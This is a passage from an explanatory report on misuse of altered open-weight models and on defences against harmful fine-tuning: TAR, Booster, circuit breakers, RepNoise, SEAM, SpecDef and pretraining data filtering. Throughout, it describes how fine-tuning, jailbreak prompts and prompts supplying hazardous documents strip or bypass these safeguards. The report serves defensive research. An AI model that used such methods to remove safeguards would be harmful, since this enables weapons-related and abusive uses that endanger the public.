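In terrorism cases, by contrast, the harm is often well documented but the model's part in it is not. Tech Against Terrorism tracks publicly known cases in which someone got practical help from AI with terrorism, extremist violence or another mass attack. Its tracker lists more than 30 cases, at least 11 AI tools and links to more than 70 deaths, according to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention organisation. These figures cover every kind of AI tool, so they don't show how many cases involved open-weight models, let alone altered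 ones. AI also didn't necessarily help cause the deaths linked to these cases.

GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, discusses three incidents from 2025: an explosion in Las Vegas, a school stabbing in Finland and an explosive device thrown onto subway tracks in New York. In Finland, the 16-year-old attacker used AI to draft his manifesto and prepare for the attack. The New York suspect claimed to have "used AI" to help make the device. GNET concludes that it is hard to tell what AI contributed to each incident.

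WXXI News reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. The claim is unconfirmed and does not include the model's name, and people in such chat rooms may boast.

| Recorded use | Link to an open-weight model | Strength of the link | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites offering role-play, chat or hacking help | Network traffic, settings pages and user discussions | Firm for the site, uncertain for any one answer | Reported child sexual abuse prompts on one site |
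| GitHub applications | The project's own code or instructions | Firm | Little or no record of use |
| CopyCop | Evidence found by Recorded Future | Fairly firm, from one company | An active influence network, with the model's effect unknown |
| Chat services on underground forums | Sellers' claims | Weak | Advertisements |
| Scam-call discussion | A recommendation of a removal tool | Very weak | Stated intention only |
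| Pro-ISIS chat room | The user's own claim | Very weak | Stated intention only |
| Tech Against Terrorism's tracker | None for the total, which covers all AI tools | None | More than 70 linked deaths |

Researchers have identified altered models with the most confidence mainly in software and services, where they can inspect the code or the traffic. No published work has linked the most serious cases of harm to an altered model.

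### What local use hides

When someone runs a model on their own computer, the hosting site has at most a record that someone downloaded the file, and the developer may not have even that. Investigators can learn more if they seize the computer, the user talks or a service leaks its data, but for most users none of these will ever happen.

This makes the number of known cases a poor guide to the true number. If investigators can trace a share *d* of all cases, then:

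$$\text{traced cases}=\text{actual cases}\times d$$

Suppose investigators trace two cases involving altered models in a year. The total would be about four if they can trace half of all cases, but about 400 if they can trace only one in 200. Nobody has a good estimate of the share they trace, so a short list of known cases is compatible with either total.

The share is almost certainly higher for closed models, because their developers can give the police evidence from users' conversations. A tracker built from public cases will therefore tend to include too many cases involving closed models and too few involving local ones. This bias could explain why altered models rarely appear in accounts of real attacks. A simpler possible explanation is that ordinary chatbots are easier to use, and people have already used them to plan mass violence despite their safeguards.

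Local use leaves as little trace of harmless activity, such as writing a violent novel or analysing confidential files with an altered model, as it does of fraud. The millions of downloads might be mostly for curiosity, fiction and private work, with very little crime. The high share of chatbots and document tools among the GitHub applications is consistent with this but can't confirm it, because a general chatbot will answer any kind of request.

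Break-ins at hospital computer networks and bombings usually become public. If altered models were causing a large increase in such attacks, it should be noticeable even if investigators never learned the cause. A small increase could go unnoticed among ordinary variation. The models' effect on fraud and propaganda is harder to judge because both were common before these models existed and depend on many other things. Abusive text generated for private use may leave no outward sign.

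Better case records would reduce this uncertainty. Police who examine a suspect's computer could note which models were on it, whether their safeguards had been removed, and what the suspect asked. Incident trackers could then list open, altered and closed models separately, and record whether the answers supplied something the offender had failed to find elsewhere. Even a few dozen such records would be more informative about harm than another count of model files.

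## Training a model to resist tampering

Nobody can watch what people do with a model on their own computers, so some researchers have tried to make the weights hard to alter. A developer would apply this defence once, before release, and it would need no cooperation from anyone who downloads the model.

### What a defence has to achieve

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) sets four conditions for a defence of this kind: resistance, stability, generalisation and trainability. It assumes an attacker who has harmful training data and full control of the model, but who can't afford to train a comparable model from scratch.

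Resistance concerns how much harmful training the model can withstand. The defender chooses a measure of harmfulness, $f$, and the highest score they will accept, $\phi$. If $M^*_t$ is the defended model after $t$ steps of harmful training, strong resistance means:

$$f(M^*_t)\le\phi\quad\text{for every number of steps } t$$

Weak resistance means the score stays below $\phi$ for a limited number of steps, which the defender tries to maximise. A defence that lasts 500 steps stops an attacker who can run only 300 but not one who can run 1,000. If Casper and colleagues are right that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, weak resistance is the realistic aim.

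Stability means that the defended model performs harmless tasks about as well as the original. Without this condition, a developer could achieve perfect resistance by overwriting the weights with random numbers. The defended model also should not become more biased or easier to jailbreak.

The defender won't have the attacker's data, so the defence has to generalise. In the easier case, the two sides use different examples of the same kind of harm, such as two sets of toxic messages. In the harder case, the defender prepares the model with toxic messages and the attacker trains it to answer dangerous questions.

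Trainability means that people can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes about as quickly as before. The paper treats this condition as optional because a model that nobody can fine-tune is still protected. But a hospital that wanted to adapt such a model would have a good reason to break the defence, and if it published the result, wrongdoers could use it too.

The choice of $\phi$ determines what counts as success. Under the stricter standard, the model must be no more harmful after an attack than the original safety-tuned model was before it. A looser standard requires only that it be less harmful than an undefended model after the same attack. The paper doesn't consider this a real defence but accepts it as an early research goal. Researchers should also test defences against attacks designed by someone who knows how they work, since a real attacker could read about them.

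### Rehearsing the attack during training

During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from what the trainer wants. The gradient gives the slope of the loss for each weight. At every step, the algorithm moves the weights a short way down the slope, and the learning rate sets how far.

A developer can simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjust the model to resist it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for this called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). TAR starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and trains it with two nested loops. The inner loop simulates an attacker by fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful data for up to 64 steps. The outer loop measures how harmful the copy has become, then adjusts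 the original weights so that a similar attack would be less effective. TAR then discards the copy and repeats the process with a new simulated attack.

The training objective is:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim\mathcal{A}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta);\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}})\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}})$$

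Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of simulated attacks, and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the weights after one of them. The tamper-resistance loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$, measures how harmful the attacked copy is on the test examples $\mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over the attacks. The second loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, rises if the unattacked model gets worse at predicting the harmless text $\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}}$, or if its internal activations on that text drift from what they were before training against the simulated attacks. $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{retain}}$ weight the two losses.

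One update is easiest to follow in a model with a single weight, using invented numbers. The weight starts at 2.00, and the simulated attack moves the copy's weight to 1.20. At 1.20, the slope of the tamper-resistance loss is −0.5, so a larger weight would make the attacked copy safer. On harmless text, the slope at 2.00 is +0.8, so a larger weight would make ordinary answers slightly worse. With $\lambda_{\text{TR}}=4$, $\lambda_{\text{retain}}=1$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is:

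$$2.00-0.1\times\big[4\times(-0.5)+1\times 0.8\big]=2.12$$

The two goals conflict, and tamper resistance determines the direction of the update because it counts four times as much. TAR measures the slope at 1.20, where the attack left the weight, but applies it to the starting weight of 2.00. It treats the attack as a fixed shift of −0.80 because tracing the exact effect of a change in the starting weight through 64 steps of attack would take too much computing. The update raises the starting weight to 2.12, so on that assumption the same attack would now end at 1.32, where the copy is safer. The assumption is only approximate, and the next rehearsal runs a new attack from 2.12.

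For refusals, Tamirisa and colleagues chose a tamper-resistance loss that is low when the attacked copy still favours a refusal over a harmful answer. For hazardous knowledge, they first tried maximising the attacker's loss, but the model learned to disrupt the first few steps of the attack and left the later ones almost unaffected. They got better results by rewarding high entropy, which means that the attacked copy spreads its predictions evenly over all possible next words. This eventually blocked the simulated attack at every step.

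The rehearsals require a lot of computation, even though the researchers reduced the amount by using intermediate points of one 64-step attack as examples of shorter attacks. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on eight high-end chips and list the computation needed to scale up as a limitation. Rehearsing more steps made the resistance last longer.

### How well TAR held up in its developers' tests

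Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama 3 8B with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The attacks differed in their data, learning rates and the algorithm that updated the weights, and in whether they changed all the weights or only a small added set. The researchers assumed that an attacker would not spend a significant fraction of the model's pretraining cost.

The test of hazardous knowledge was WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons but don't ask for anything dangerous. Each has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

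| Subject | No defence | Best of four other methods, after attack | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

The attacks recovered most of the knowledge that the other methods had suppressed, but accuracy stayed close to chance in models trained with TAR. Most of this resistance came from the rehearsals, since biosecurity accuracy rose to 61.6% after the attacks when a model had only the initial safeguard. TAR also lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

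TAR held against most of the 26 attacks, but it was less reliable against some lightweight forms of fine-tuning and some learning rates unlike those in the rehearsals. The results after attack are averages, which hide this variation, and an attacker needs only one method that works. The biosecurity average of 35.2% could result from every attack recovering a little knowledge, or from about four recovering everything and the rest nothing. The published results fall between these extremes.

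TAR did much less to protect refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded against the TAR model 63.9% of the time on average (the paper's text gives 61.7%), compared with 72.5% for the ordinary safety-tuned model. TAR therefore met only the looser standard, because the defended model was less harmful than the undefended one but still answered most of the requests. Qi and colleagues needed only six updates to remove most of a Llama 2 chat model's refusals, so resisting hundreds of steps, as TAR did in the knowledge tests, is a large improvement. But 500 steps on a model of this size is a small job for an attacker with the million-dollar budget that OpenAI imagined.

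An early version of TAR failed against a kind of attack not included in the rehearsals. When the researchers added a short version of that attack to the rehearsals, biosecurity accuracy after the attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. This shows that a developer can repair a known weakness before release. After release, attackers can look for others, and the developer can no longer change the copies they hold. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) later found in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* that several defences of this general kind overfit to the attacker they are designed to resist.

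TAR left the model trainable. Fine-tuning the biosecurity version on economics texts raised its score on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. However, when TAR blocked an attack, the model also lost general knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues don't mind if this happens to an attacker, but they warn that a company could damage its own model by fine-tuning it on data that happened to include some of the hazardous material.

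### Shorter rehearsals

Booster rehearses only a single step of the attack. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, designed it for companies that fine-tune models on data their customers upload, some of which may be harmful. The company controls the training in this setting, whereas an attacker with open weights can choose how long to train and how. Booster minimises:

$$s(w)+\lambda\left[h(w)-h\!\left(w-\rho\,\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert}\right)\right]$$

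The weights are $w$, $s(w)$ is the loss on examples of safe answers, and $h(w)$ is the loss on harmful ones. The second $h$ is the harmful loss after one simulated step of length $\rho$ down its gradient, and $\lambda$ sets how much the bracketed term counts. If one step would reduce the harmful loss from 3.0 to 2.4, the bracketed term is 0.6. The aim is to bring this term towards zero during training, so that an attacker's step barely reduces the harmful loss.

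Huang and colleagues report that Booster's average harmfulness scores were up to 17.26% lower than those of Vaccine, an earlier method, while models performed about as well on customers' own tasks. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal activations on safe examples, as harmful fine-tuning would, and trains the model to give the safe answer anyway. T-Vaccine does this only in selected layers, as Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) note in *Self-Destructive Language Models*. These methods need much less computation than TAR, but TAR's experiments suggest a weakness in Booster. A model can learn to disrupt the start of an attack without resisting the rest, and Booster would not reveal this because it simulates only one step.

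### Disrupting harmful representations

Other defences act on a model's internal activations. If the activations for harmful text no longer carry usable information, the layers that follow can't turn them into a harmful answer. Researchers often compare two lists of activations, $u$ and $v$, by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 when the lists point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

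*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) presents a method that trains the model until its activations on harmful text are at right angles to the original ones. The training also keeps activations on harmless text and on refusals close to the originals. Leaving out the refusals made the model more robust but less capable.

To check the mechanism, the researchers wrote the start of a harmful answer for the model and compared its activations with those of the original model. The activations had changed direction as intended, but they had often become much larger too, which the training had not directly aimed for. The researchers also considered the simpler option of monitoring the activations for signs of harm, without changing them, and stopping the answer when any appeared. On an open-weight model, the user could switch such a monitor off.

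Circuit breakers change a model's weights to make it resist jailbreaks, but they give little protection against further changes to the weights. In Tamirisa and colleagues' tests, a model with circuit breakers resisted jailbreak prompts until it was fine-tuned. After the five fine-tuning attacks, the prompts succeeded 84.8% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary safety-tuned model.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes a method that disturbs the activations on purpose during training. It treats the model as two parts, $A_\theta$, which turns a request $x_i$ into activations, and $B_\theta$, which turns activations into an answer. In simplified form, it minimises:

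$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(B_\theta(A_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\;y_i\big),\qquad \lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon$$

For each request, the method searches for the disturbance $\delta_i$ that pushes the model hardest towards a harmful answer. It then trains the weights so that the model gives the harmless answer $y_i$ despite it. The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the disturbance small enough that a good answer remains possible.

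This should help somewhat against tampering, because changing the weights also changes the activations. But an attacker who keeps fine-tuning can move the activations well beyond $\epsilon$, where the model's behaviour is no longer guaranteed by the training.

*Representation Noising* (2024) introduces RepNoise, a defence against harmful fine-tuning designed for cases where the defender loses all control once the weights are released. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) divides RepNoise's training objective into three parts. One makes the model worse at predicting harmful text, and another preserves its performance on harmless tasks. The third pushes the activations for harmful text towards random noise at every layer, so that they contain as little information as possible about the text. An attacker would then have to rebuild the missing information, which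 should take longer than turning off refusals.

The RepNoise paper claims protection only against in-distribution attacks, in which the attacker's data resemble the defender's. It leaves open whether the defence generalises to the harder case, in which the data differ. In Tamirisa and colleagues' tests, jailbreak prompts succeeded 74.5% of the time against a RepNoise model after fine-tuning, compared with 72.5% against an ordinary model. This small difference means little because the RepNoise model was built on Llama 2, whereas the ordinary model was Llama 3.

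Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for RepNoise's weakness. They compared the gradients that harmful and harmless data produce in a RepNoise model. The harmful gradients were scattered, as expected given the noise, but their sum over many batches pointed in roughly the same direction as that of the harmless ones. An attacker with more data or a higher learning rate would therefore still make progress.

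### Making harmful training damage the model

SEAM, Wang and colleagues' own method, lets harmful training proceed but tries to make it ruin the model. Suppose $g_{\text{harm}}$ is the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and $g_{\text{ok}}$ the gradient on ordinary ones. When an attacker takes one step with learning rate $\eta$, the loss on ordinary tasks changes by approximately:

$$-\eta\;g_{\text{harm}}\cdot g_{\text{ok}}$$

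If the two gradients point the same way, the attacker's step also helps with ordinary tasks. If they point in opposite directions, every step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. In a model with two weights, let $g_{\text{harm}}$ be (3, 4) and $\eta$ be 0.01:

| Gradient on ordinary tasks | Cosine with (3, 4) | Change in ordinary loss after one harmful step |
|---|---|---|
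| (4, 3) | 0.96 | −0.24 (slightly better) |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| (−4, −3) | −0.96 | +0.24 (slightly worse) |

SEAM tries to bring the model into the state in the last row, by including the cosine in its training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}}(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}(\theta)+\beta\cos(g_{\text{harm}},\,g_{\text{ok}})$$

Minimising the third term pushes the cosine towards −1. The first term makes the model worse at producing harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps to restore this ability and does more damage to the model. The second term trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the second and third terms. When Wang and colleagues left out the cosine term, attacks no longer harmed ordinary performance. Without the refusal term, the model performed close to random guessing.

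The unlearning term is needed partly because the cosine ignores the gradients' lengths. The opposed gradients (3, 4) and (−0.04, −0.03) have the same cosine as those in the last row, but each step does one hundredth of the damage.

Training on a cosine between gradients requires knowing how the gradients change as the weights move. Recording this in full would take a table with one entry for every pair of weights, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion weights. Wang and colleagues instead shift the weights very slightly, compute the gradients again and use the difference. They prove a limit on the error this introduces.

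They tested the method mainly on Llama 2 7B, with similar results on four other models of 3 to 8 billion weights. Their attacks varied the amount of harmful data, the learning rate, the updating algorithm and the share of weights that changed. They called a model compromised if it scored above 10% for harmfulness and averaged above 30% on four ordinary tests. The original model averaged about 52% on those tests. No attack in their main comparison met both conditions. Weak attacks left the model harmless, and the strongest pushed its average on the ordinary tests below 30%.

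In two further tests, the SEAM model scored closer to the harmfulness threshold. When a fifth of the attacker's data was harmful and the rest ordinary, it scored 9.5%, just under the threshold, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model. In the other test, the researchers trained the defence on seven categories of harm and attacked the model with the others. The weakest attack gave a harmfulness score of 11.7% and an ordinary score of 49.7%, which counts as compromised by the researchers' own definition. The undefended model scored 27.1% for harmfulness, so SEAM still helped, but it protected less completely against unfamiliar harms than the main results suggest.

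Self-destruction is also a weaker deterrent than it sounds. Wang and colleagues found a collapsed model extremely hard to restore, but the attacker loses only one training run and can start again from the original download with different settings.

Some attackers in the tests knew about the defence, including one who trained the model on ordinary tasks at the same time to preserve its abilities. Wang and colleagues say that future work should examine such attacks more closely, and that the method's effect on very large models is unknown. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) has since tested SEAM and TAR and found both susceptible to simple attacks.

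### Making harmful training slow

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, ask what determines how many steps an attacker needs. Convergence is the process by which training settles on a solution. For ordinary gradient descent, the standard estimate of the number of steps, $k$, is:

$$k\ge\left(\frac{L\,d}{\epsilon}\right)^2$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the starting weights to the solution, $\epsilon$ is how flat the slope must become before training counts as finished, and $L$ limits how sharply the loss can curve. A defender could try to increase $d$, but a pretrained model is already close to the solutions for most tasks, and attempts to move it further away have not worked well. Another option is to trap the attacker's training in a poor solution, but such traps are rare in large networks and very hard to find. The remaining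 option is to change the curvature, $L$.

A loss with one weight shows how curvature limits the learning rate. Let the loss be $\tfrac12 L\theta^2$, which is lowest at $\theta=0$. Its slope is $L\theta$, so each training step gives:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\eta L\theta=(1-\eta L)\,\theta$$

With a learning rate of $\eta=1/L$, the weight reaches the minimum in one step. Between $1/L$ and $2/L$, it overshoots but gets closer each time. Above $2/L$, every step takes it further away. If $L$ is 2, any learning rate below 1 works, but if a defence raises $L$ to 2,000, the limit falls to 0.001. A learning rate of 0.0011 then multiplies the weight by −1.2 at each step, so a weight that starts at 1 goes to −1.2, 1.44 and −1.73, and training diverges.

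A low learning rate doesn't slow the attacker in this example, since a rate of $1/L$ still finishes in one step. It does slow the attacker when the model has other weights with lower curvature. Suppose a second weight has a curvature of 2, and the first weight's curvature forces the attacker to use a learning rate of 0.0005. Each step then removes only 0.1% of the second weight's remaining distance, so covering 99% of it takes about 4,600 steps. If the defender raises the first weight's curvature far enough, the permitted steps become too small to have any practical effect.

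Rosati and colleagues developed SpecDef, a method that greatly increases the curvature while leaving the model's answers almost unchanged. It needs no further training, and applying it to ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights took less than 15 seconds. They tested it against fine-tuning meant to restore hazardous knowledge or remove refusals, and against attempts to retrain an image generator. At high enough strength, SpecDef made training break down with every learning rate and training algorithm they tried, including algorithms that take account of curvature, which might have been expected to cope better.

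In tests of harmful fine-tuning on Llama 3.1 8B, only the highest of the six defence strengths made every run break down. At lower strengths, some runs reached a high harmfulness score in fewer steps than on the undefended model, because steeper slopes can speed up training when the steps are still small enough to be stable. A developer who applied the defence too weakly might therefore make the attacker's work easier.

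SpecDef also fails the trainability condition, because it obstructs harmless fine-tuning as much as harmful fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that future versions might obstruct training on only some kinds of data. BECON, a method in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), is designed to preserve harmless fine-tuning. It slows harmful fine-tuning without preventing it, and strengthening the resistance somewhat reduces overall performance.

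Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who understands the defence can undo any of a broad class of methods that slow convergence, with effort that grows only linearly with the size of the model. These methods can therefore offer only weak resistance. They may deter people with little skill or computing power, but the researchers don't expect them to stop a state that wants help with weapons.

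The result does less to rule out protection against accidents. Rosati and colleagues distinguish security, which assumes a motivated attacker, from safety, which includes cases where nobody means to remove the safeguards. A company that weakens a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless data isn't trying to get round the defence, so a defence that an expert could undo might still preserve the refusals. SpecDef in its present form would do so only by preventing the company from fine-tuning the model at all.

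## Keeping hazardous knowledge out of the training data

TAR, SEAM and SpecDef start with a model that may already have learned hazardous material and try to make that knowledge hard to recover. A developer can instead filter the material out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. Someone who removes the model's refusals must then also teach it the subject, which takes suitable texts as well as computing power.

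Pretraining data filtering covers fewer kinds of harm than refusals do. It can't stop a model from writing a threatening letter, because that takes no special knowledge. It also has to happen before the most expensive stage of training, so a developer who finds a gap in the filter afterwards may have to repeat much of that stage to close it.

### A filter in two stages

The most thorough public test so far concerns biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of the same design from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and varied the training data. Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from general web text, and the last 50 billion included more instructional and specialised material. Filtering left fewer documents, so the team used some of the remaining ones twice to give the filtered models the same total.

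Their filter begins with a blocklist of terms such as "pathogen", which a language model compiled from 24,453 scientific documents related to hazardous biology. A document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training data. About 92% of documents passed at this stage, which takes very little compute because it only looks up words.

A small classifier then estimates how likely each remaining document is to contain hazardous content. The researchers had trained it on 198,184 labelled examples, including ordinary biology texts. A leaflet on hospital hygiene, for instance, might mention pathogens several times, and the classifier should return it to the training data. Because it processed only about one document in twelve, the classifier required an estimated 0.83% as much computation as training the language model.

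Of the two filtered models in the main comparison, only one used the classifier, and only in the last phase. For the "strong" filter, the researchers removed every document that the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the last. For the "weak" filter, they did the same in the first phase, then used the classifier in the last, which reduced the share removed to 4.96%.

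O'Brien and colleagues compared these models with an unfiltered one and with unfiltered models they had protected after pretraining, including one with circuit breakers and another with both circuit breakers and latent adversarial training. They left out TAR because they thought training it took too much compute and was too delicate.

### What slips through and what is lost

A filter can fail by letting hazardous documents through or by throwing harmless ones away. Two measures describe these errors:

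$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{hazardous documents removed}}{\text{all hazardous documents}},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{\text{hazardous documents removed}}{\text{all documents removed}}$$

Suppose a corpus has 100 million documents, of which 100,000 are hazardous. A blocklist flags 99% of the hazardous documents and 8% of the harmless ones. A classifier then reviews the flagged documents and correctly labels 95% of each kind. All these numbers are invented.

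| | Blocklist alone | Blocklist, then classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents removed | 99,000 | 94,050 |
| Hazardous documents that slip through | 1,000 | 5,950 |
| Harmless documents lost | 7,992,000 | 399,600 |
| Recall | 99% | 94% |
| Precision | 1.2% | 19% |

Adding the classifier keeps about 7.6 million harmless documents in the training data, but increases the number of hazardous ones that get through nearly sixfold. Four out of five discarded documents are still harmless, because hazardous ones are so rare. The harmless documents lost would also come mostly from medicine and biology, where a developer might want the model to perform well.

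A filter with high recall can still leave many hazardous facts in the training data, because removing a fact means catching every document that contains it. If a filter has recall *r* and its errors are independent, the chance that it removes all *n* documents containing a fact is $r^n$. For a fact that appears in 20 documents, this is about 82% when recall is 99%, but only 29% when recall is 94%. Real errors aren't independent, since a filter that misses one unusual wording will tend to miss it everywhere. A single surviving mention may also be too little for the model to learn from.

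O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much text rather than too little. They found no loss of unrelated knowledge on standard tests, but they caution that discarding so much could affect a model in ways those tests miss.

### Ten thousand steps of retraining

O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' biology knowledge with questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Tamirisa and colleagues used for TAR. They found that a model could score 46% just by choosing the longest answer, when blind guessing should give 25%, so they made two stricter versions. One kept only 868 questions that at least one of three other models got wrong when shown the answer options alone. The other scored each possible answer to 1,076 questions separately, so that the model couldn't compare them.

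Before any attack, filtering had no clear advantage over the other defences. The filtered models scored at about chance when the researchers presented each answer separately, but circuit breakers did slightly better on the ordinary multiple-choice questions.

The advantage of filtering appeared when the researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning each one on the hazardous-biology documents for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with existing defences added after pretraining. The researchers also tried disturbing the models' internal activations. This worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions but failed when each answer was scored separately, so it may have improved the models' guessing more than their knowledge.

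Filtering also kept working after harmless fine-tuning. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on encyclopaedia articles, circuit breakers quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology did not increase. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own documents is therefore unlikely to bring the hazardous knowledge back by accident, as long as those documents don't contain it.

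Withstanding 10,000 steps offers less protection against a determined attacker than it sounds. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and 300 million tokens is roughly 0.05% of the models' training data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost.

They expect the texts to be harder to obtain. Creating the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000, and those are fairly harmless stand-ins for hazardous knowledge. An attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find experts willing to help, which would stop most individuals but not a government. It would stop fewer people over time if someone who had paid for the training published the trained model, because anyone could then download it.

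The choice of models limits how far these results apply. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model scored 50% on the original WMDP biology test, and their models are weaker than other open models of similar size. None had the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. A much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from ordinary biology, and tests on small models wouldn't reveal this.

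### When the prompt supplies the knowledge

A model can use a fact it never learned if the fact appears in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each meant to be hard for a non-expert alone but trivial for one who had the abstract. The filtered models, like the unfiltered model, did well when given the abstract.

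An attacker who can give the model the right document already has it, so the model may add little. O'Brien and colleagues make this point about web search, which a person can use without the model. The argument is weaker when the document is a long technical paper that the attacker can't follow, because a model could explain it or combine it with other papers.

Circuit breakers helped here because they disrupt the processing of hazardous text wherever it comes from. Filtered models that also had circuit breakers resisted answering even when the abstract contained the answer. The combination also resisted prompts containing 16 worked examples, which had succeeded against filtering alone, and was more robust when the researchers disturbed the activations. It resisted fine-tuning at most slightly better than filtering alone did.

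No combination of defences withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract. Once fine-tuned, a model could answer from the abstract whether or not it had circuit breakers. Fine-tuning probably disabled the circuit breakers, so the filtered model's only remaining protection was its lack of hazardous knowledge, and the abstract supplied that knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information to the training data, hoping this would make it harder to train the correct information into a model later than leaving the subject out would. They used a language model to rewrite the hazardous-biology documents with errors, some subtle and some glaring. The altered documents seemed to slow later attacks slightly, but they often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even incorrect biology gave the models enough exposure to the subject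 to improve their guesses.

### Why gpt-oss looks less ignorant

OpenAI filtered hazardous documents out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss, but the model still did well in biology once it stopped refusing. In the worst-case test by Wallace and colleagues, most of the altered version's improvement came from removing refusals and adding web browsing. This suggests that much of the relevant knowledge was still in the weights or easy to find online, and that filtering did little to limit what the model could do.

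We can't tell from these scores alone how much the filter achieved without comparing them with those of an unfiltered gpt-oss. O'Brien and colleagues note that OpenAI and other large developers have mentioned filtering without saying precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. OpenAI may have removed a much smaller share of the relevant text than the one document in twelve that O'Brien and colleagues discarded.

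Size could also explain part of the difference, since the larger gpt-oss model has about 17 times as many weights as the *Deep Ignorance* models. Its training in reasoning may help it reach conclusions that a small model would have to memorise. The browsing result fits the open-book experiment well, because filtering the training data can't stop a model from using information it can look up.

The two sets of results are compatible. Filtering can make specialised knowledge hard to restore in a small model with no outside help. The results give much less reason to expect the same from a large model with a browser, unless its developer publishes a test comparing it with an unfiltered version.

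### Knowledge and willingness

Filtering has worked less well against toxic language than against hazardous biology. Maini and colleagues (2025) filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text out of the training data, then safety-tuned the resulting models. Some jailbreaks worked better on these models than on unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on the same models and found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

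One proposed explanation is that a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this applies to tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crime, but not to precise knowledge. A laboratory technique may appear in only a few thousand documents, and a model trained on none of them can't easily infer the details. Insults use common words and simple grammar, so a model can produce them even if it was trained only on polite text.

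Persuasion is probably even harder to filter out. A model could learn it from advertisements, political speeches, novels and letters of complaint, and removing all of these would make it much worse at writing. The same goes for fraud. A message that impersonates a bank is harmful because the sender is lying, but it looks almost the same as a real one.

Filtering therefore does little to prevent many of the known harmful uses of altered models, such as propaganda and abusive role-play. It best suits fields where the dangerous knowledge is specialised, hard to infer and of little use for ordinary tasks.

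### Removing words instead of documents

A mostly harmless document can contain a few hazardous sentences. Discarding it loses the harmless text, but keeping it leaves the hazardous sentences in the training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, point out that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from phrases scattered through English documents, so removing every document written in French would not have prevented this.

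Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens instead. They lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

A language model normally learns by predicting every token in a text. In the gentler version of their method, the model reads the medical tokens but learns nothing from predicting them. Its training loss becomes:

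$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{\sum_t m_t}\sum_t m_t\,\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

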